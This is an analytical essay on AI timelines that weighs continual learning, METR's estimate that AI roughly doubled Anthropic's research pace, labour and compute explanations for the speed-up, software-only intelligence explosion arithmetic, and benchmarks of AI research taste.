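The strongest evidence that AI can do without a new method is how much work it already does without one. Claude came to write most of Anthropic's code without anything like human continual learning. Coding is unusually well suited to an AI that relies on notes, because the files record most of what earlier work achieved, and tests catch many of the mistakes an agent makes when it doesn't remember that work. But much other office work also depends on facts and rules that somebody could write down.

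The case for a new method is strongest in work that depends on taste or on knowing particular people. Patel's human editors improved through many small adjustments they might struggle to describe. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz was less worried than Patel that such gaps would slow progress.

Notes and longer inputs will probably be enough for AI to take over a large share of office work, including most programming. They seem much less likely to be enough for every job, so the need for continual learning is a better argument for late full automation than for a late SAR. If full automation needs a new idea, Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years reflects how little anyone knows about when it will come, though automated researchers might find it first.

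A company could test whether models can learn on the job by giving the same work to four groups for six months: new employees, agents that start afresh every day, agents with notes and long inputs, and agents whose weights change every night. All the agents would use the same underlying model. The company would measure how much each group improves, because an agent could start out better than a person and still learn nothing, and would retest the agents' old skills each month to detect forgetting. If the agents with notes improved about as fast as the employees, continual learning would no longer be a good reason to expect long timelines. If they stopped improving after a week or two while the employees kept getting better, the missing ability would look fundamental, and the results from the agents with changing weights would indicate how close anyone was to supplying it.

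## Whether automated AI research would remove these limits

Reliability, learning from few examples and lasting memory are problems that AI researchers already work on, so the best reply to the case for longer timelines is that AI only has to become good at AI research. Automated researchers could then solve the remaining problems much faster than people would, even if each one seems likely to take human researchers ten years.

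People who make this argument can leave open how agents will gain their next nine of reliability, but they have to show that AI can take over the research soon, that progress would then become far faster, and that the gains would reach jobs outside AI.

### Patel's change of mind

This reply persuaded Dwarkesh Patel in the autumn of 2026, after he had argued for a year and a half that missing learning abilities hold models back. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In his essay of 13 November, he expected it by 2030 and thought it could plausibly come in 2027.

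He begins with signs that AI is already speeding up AI research. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of AI users went from using about $1,000 of computing a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Claude had come to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research work. METR had also just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The first two facts are about how much researchers use AI, so METR's estimate is the main evidence of a speedup.

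Patel expects AI to improve at AI research as it did at mathematics, which also has clear tests of success. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school math competition. They won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in the autumn of 2026. He infers that AI as good as the best human researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months.

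Patel's boldest claim is that automated researchers would then fit the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year. Those models came out about six years apart, so this implies roughly a sixfold speed-up. In his replies to critics, he expects AI to become as broadly capable as people within a year of a model such as GPT-7 or GPT-8 automating the research, and then to overtake them quickly.

The comparison with mathematics is a good reason to expect AI to become very good at well-defined research problems, but a poor guide to how fast research as a whole would go. A mathematician can test an idea by thinking, while an AI researcher often has to train a model. Patel's sixfold figure is a guess about how much this difference matters. His essay is not fully independent of the AI Futures Project's forecasts, because Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, worked with him on large parts of the essay.

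### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse the data. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that almost everything the public knew about these subjects had previously come from the companies themselves.

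The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis. Overall, METR judged the speed-up to be about twofold on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

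In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that internal models rule out a single jump when Mythos came out, with ordinary progress before and after it. Someone who looked only at public models could see that pattern. The most recent internal model raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, so the pace with AI's contribution alone would be

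1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

The AI Futures Project's much earlier dates depend on this figure, which is very uncertain because it is the product of an uncertain measurement and a guess. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, as assumed here, the two ends of the confidence interval give 1.4 and 2.4. If AI caused only half of it, the central estimate would fall to about 1.45.

A constant speed-up of 1.7 times would not be enough for the shortest timelines, because the ten years of work that Karpathy saw ahead in October 2025 would still take about six, ending in 2031. If the pace were instead 1.7 times normal in the first year and doubled each year after that, the same work would take less than three years, ending in 2028. Most of the difference between a short timeline and a moderately long one therefore depends on whether the speed-up will keep growing.

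Lorica reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks and METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The redacted evidence could therefore be stronger than the published evidence but still not decisive.

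Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a speedup of more than twofold plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

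### How much faster researchers have become

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026):

1. Models improve because developers use more computing power for training and because better software gets more out of that power. If software normally supplies half to two-thirds of the progress and training compute stays on trend, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times.
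2. Better software requires both research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, doubling the labour alone raises the output by only √2. Labour therefore has to speed up by the square of the gain in software, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the labour speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months, Cotra thinks it might have to be about 10.

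That is close to the speed-up of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in an informal poll in October. But the staff answered by clicking emoji in the company's chat system, and METR treated the poll as very loose evidence. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In METR's trial of early 2025, developers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings. He had shown that a labour speed-up of 7 could explain most of the acceleration, but by late November he thought that 7 was implausible. It would mean that Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up the newest AI. The 98% is so high because seven researchers have to coordinate with one another, so one who works seven times as fast is worth far more than seven ordinary ones. Tadepalli's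 figure implies that such a researcher is worth about 49.

Cotra accepts that consequence. She compares a tenfold speed-up to a bubble in which researchers get ten days for each day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it however many people it hired. The two agree on what the number means but disagree about whether it is correct.

OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power or staff they would give up to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answers were 30% of the computing power or 40% of the staff. Tadepalli converts both answers into a labour speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 10% to 12% faster.

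The survey is better evidence than a poll in which people estimate a multiple directly, because respondents have to consider what they would give up. But it compares new models with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, the month Karpathy thought coding agents began to work. The 1.3 therefore excludes any speedup that GPT-5.2 had already provided. If GPT-5.2 had made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total would be about 2. The survey also covers a different company. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be higher than 1.3, but not by a lot.

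### Computing power for experiments

More experiments could explain much of the gain. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli points out that it didn't rule out faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses to test ideas. He uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

Here *L* is research labour and *C* is computing power for experiments. If software normally supplies two-thirds of progress and training compute the rest, the overall speed-up is

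speed-up = 1/3 + 2/3 × *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* and *C* are now measured relative to their old trends. Several combinations are worth comparing:

| Labour, relative to trend | Experimental computing, relative to trend | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.24 |
| 4.7 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 2.35 | 2.35 | 1.9 |
| 1.3 | 4.8 | 1.9 |

The formula leaves out the rising difficulty of new ideas, so the true requirements would be higher. Even so, it shows that researchers a little over twice as fast, rather than seven times as fast, could account for METR's 1.9 if their computing power for experiments had also grown to a little over twice its trend. The lowest estimates of AI's contribution are hard to reconcile with METR's figure, because a labour speed-up of 1.3 would require nearly five times the usual computing power for experiments, as the last row shows.

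*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), a second post from the end of November, argues that Anthropic had good reason to expand labour and computing power together, because researchers who produce ideas twice as fast need twice as much computing power to test them. If the two grew at the same rate, labour would account for 55% of their combined effect. Applying that share to METR's 80% leaves 44% attributable to AI.

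He is probably right that computing power for experiments contributed a lot. It is harder to say whether it grew in proportion, because chips are scarce and a lab also needs them to train models and serve customers. It also matters what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic moved chips to experiments because AI was producing more ideas than researchers could test, the extra progress was still due to AI.

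Tadepalli's distinction matters for forecasting, though, because a lab can keep improving its AI researchers but can move its existing chips to experiments only once. If it already uses 40% of its chips for experiments, moving the rest would multiply its experiments by 2.5 and leave none for training new models or serving customers. After that, experiments can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. The more of the recent acceleration came from moving chips, the less we should expect it to continue.

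### Whether Anthropic was catching up

A possible rival explanation is that Anthropic's progress sped up because it benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. In November 2026 nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that progress at OpenAI had roughly doubled in speed once before, in mid-to-late 2024, when the company began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nobody credited that speedup to coding agents, which were still poor. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but showed a similar one about a year later.

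This fits METR's finding that the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from every developer. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A late start on reasoning would have a similar effect, because the other developers had already had their jump. If the true acceleration is 1.4 and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution is a speed-up of about 1.3, at the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that Greenblatt had expected for the year.

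METR agrees that causes other than AI probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but it claims that AI is the main reason progress was still so fast a year later. Outsiders cannot check this claim because of the redactions. The catching-up explanation would become much less plausible if Anthropic's progress sped up again in 2027, since a company can adopt reasoning only once.

Google DeepMind's recent models are also evidence against the view that automated AI researchers already determine which company leads. Tadepalli had thought Google could no longer compete for the lead, because he assumed that Anthropic's and OpenAI's stronger internal models would keep them ahead. Then Google released Gemini 4, which did very well on benchmarks. Google's published figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. Google may still be behind on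 internal models, and it has an enormous supply of chips, so its success is only modest evidence against a large effect from AI.

### The software-only intelligence explosion

Ege Erdil's main doubt is whether a software-only intelligence explosion would follow if AI eventually took over all of the research while the stock of chips and real-world data stayed roughly fixed. Such an explosion requires each improvement to yield more research progress than is needed to make the next one.

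The condition is easiest to see with doublings. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, and the next doubling takes *c* times as much research as the last, because the easier ideas are gone. Then

time for the next doubling = (*c*/2) × time for the last doubling

If *c* is 1.5 and the first doubling takes six months, the next takes four and a half months and the one after that less than three and a half. If *c* stayed at 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years, but it would rise at some point as software approached whatever limit there is. If *c* is 2.5, the second doubling takes seven and a half months and the third more than nine, so progress slows even though AI does all the work.

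We can estimate *c* from how much research past improvements required, but the available data give very different answers. If research effort doubled every year, one common estimate, that software efficiency tripled every year, implies that each doubling of efficiency took about 1.5 times as much research as the one before. Patel and Han found only a 15-fold gain over six years in their small experiments, which implies a factor of 2.9 under the same assumption. An explosion requires *c* to be below 2, so the first estimate implies an explosion and the second a slowdown. Patel and Han's experiments don't measure the gains from better software in very large training runs, so 2.9 is probably too high, but nobody knows by how much.

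A shortage of experiments makes the condition stricter. If the number of automated researchers doubles while their chips stay the same, Greenblatt's formula gives only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as much research. Then *c* has to be below 1.46 rather than 2, and even the threefold estimate, which puts *c* at about 1.55, narrowly fails. Each doubling would take about 6% longer than the last. Progress would still be very fast for a while, but it wouldn't be an explosion.

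These numbers are too rough to show that Erdil is right, but they support his view that the evidence doesn't justify much confidence either way. In his discussion with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, Erdil adds that the cycle would have to continue through many factors of ten. A value of *c* that is low enough today could therefore be too high after the first few doublings.

Better software could partly make up for the missing chips by reducing the compute each experiment needs, though this helps less if researchers have to test their ideas on the largest models. AI could also choose its experiments better, so that it needs fewer of them.

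### Choosing better experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a benchmark that measures this skill by separating the choice of experiments from the coding. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second model, which is the same in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single powerful GPU and reports the results. The Researcher then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed.

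The eight tasks include selecting pretraining data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn hired 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours first. At least two experts attempted each task with the same second model and the same budget, and the best attempt became the standard. If a model needs 10 GPU-hours to reach a score that took the expert 20, it counts as twice as efficient as the expert.

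The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it is fairly clear that the model was ahead, but uncertain by how much. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

Judged by their scores when the budget ran out, however, models improved at a constant rate, doubling every 14.6 months. The two trends are compatible because most of the gain on such tasks comes early. A model might match the expert's final score after 10 hours rather than 40 and then improve on it only slightly in the remaining 30.

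Efficiency is the more relevant measure if experimental computing is the bottleneck, because halving the GPU-hours a researcher needs is as useful as doubling the number of GPUs. If efficiency in choosing experiments doubled each time software did, *c* in the calculation above would again only have to be below 2. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the probability that improvements in research taste alone would sustain an explosion rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive substitution, and it assumes that a trend less than a year old will continue and that the skill carries over to research at the labs.

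That second assumption is doubtful, because the tasks in TasteVal were deliberately chosen to have quick feedback and results that are easy to check. A researcher who picks a bad experiment in TasteVal loses an hour or two on one GPU. The most expensive decisions at a lab concern training runs that take months, so people get few chances to practise making them. The experts also had at most a couple of days to prepare, whereas a lab's senior researchers have spent years on their problems.

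TasteVal also gives the model a problem to solve, so it doesn't test whether AI can choose problems. The evidence on that is less favourable:

- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. They used 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had mostly agreed. Claude Fable 5 chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They estimate that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time.
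- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what people published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of human research but were far behind on the specific approaches.

Both tests count agreement with people as success, so a model with better judgement than the field would lose marks where it disagreed. A model that proposed something as original as the Transformer would probably have done badly on the second test. But a model with excellent judgement should still agree with experts on clear cases more than 60% of the time. So AI seems to have become very good at choosing the next experiment on a given problem, but remains much weaker at choosing which problems to work on.

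This may be enough to speed up research for a long time, as long as a few people keep choosing the directions. But an SAR has to work without those people, and an intelligence explosion requires a closed cycle, so this is not enough for either.

### From AI research to other work

METR studied only AI research. Someone who expects a shortage of data in other fields to delay TED-AI, as in Tadepalli's example, would therefore have no reason to change their mind even if METR's estimate were exactly right. METR's figures also come mostly from tasks with clear answers, so they may overstate progress on the work that people with longer timelines worry about.

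Kokotajlo replies that automated researchers would soon fix inefficient learning itself, and that the resulting AI could learn flexibly from all sorts of experience.

This is a strong reply for learning methods. The amount of data a model needs to reach a given score is easy to measure, and automated researchers should do best on that kind of problem. If they found a learning method as good as the brain's, a company would no longer need a practice environment for every profession, because the AI could learn on the job.

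Such an AI would also gain experience much faster than a person. A thousand copies that each worked as a sales agent for a month would have more than 80 years of experience between them, and if they could combine what they had learned, each could use all of it. Even people who expect a long delay between an SAR and TED-AI should accept that pooling experience could shorten that delay from decades to a few years in work where results come quickly.

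The reply is weaker where results take a long time to arrive. A thousand copies of an AI can't find out in a month whether a year-long project was a good idea. They could run many projects at once and learn a lot from each, but they would still have to wait the year, and companies would first have to trust them with the projects. Physical work has similar delays, because someone has to build the robots. These delays add up to years rather than decades, unless each round of experience reveals a new weakness that takes another round to fix. Karpathy found this pattern with self-driving cars.

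Kokotajlo's argument also requires AI to automate its own research before it has the abilities that this research is supposed to supply. This is plausible, because coding agents have improved a lot without lasting memory. But if choosing research problems requires judgement that people build up over years on the job, AI would need better learning before it could automate the search for better learning. People would then have to make that advance themselves, with AI's help, and Sutskever's 5 to 20 years would again be a reasonable guess.

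### Evidence that would settle the question

A lab could measure how much AI speeds up its researchers by randomly assigning teams to use either its newest model or one from a year earlier. It would give every team the same computing power for experiments, then compare how much each had improved training efficiency after three months. This would separate the effect of better AI from that of more computing power, which neither staff surveys nor METR's benchmark trend can do. The lab would lose some progress in the teams using the older model, but the experiment would need only a small part of its staff.

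Labs could also publish how they divide their computing power among experiments, training and customers. Anthropic proposed publishing such figures regularly in September. If computing power for experiments had stayed on trend since October 2025, Tadepalli's main objection would fail, and Cotra's estimate of a tenfold labour speed-up would look much more realistic. If it had grown to four or five times the level the trend predicted, the extra computing power would explain most of the acceleration.

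A lab could test for an explosion by giving automated researchers a fixed set of chips and recording how long each doubling of software efficiency took. If each doubling took less time than the last, that would be very strong evidence for Kokotajlo's view, and even three or four such doublings would be more informative than any estimate from past data. The test would be dangerous if the doublings did speed up, because the lab would be starting the process that several of its leaders want to limit. A safer version would restrict the automated researchers to small models and stop after a few doublings, but the results might not hold for large models.

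None of these experiments would show whether the gains reach other professions. To test that, a lab could set aside a few kinds of work, such as sales or music transcription, and collect no training data for them. If models built with automated research improved at this work nearly as fast as at coding, Kokotajlo would be right that better learning can make up for missing data. If they improved only after someone collected the data, full automation could still take until the 2040s even if an SAR arrived in 2027.
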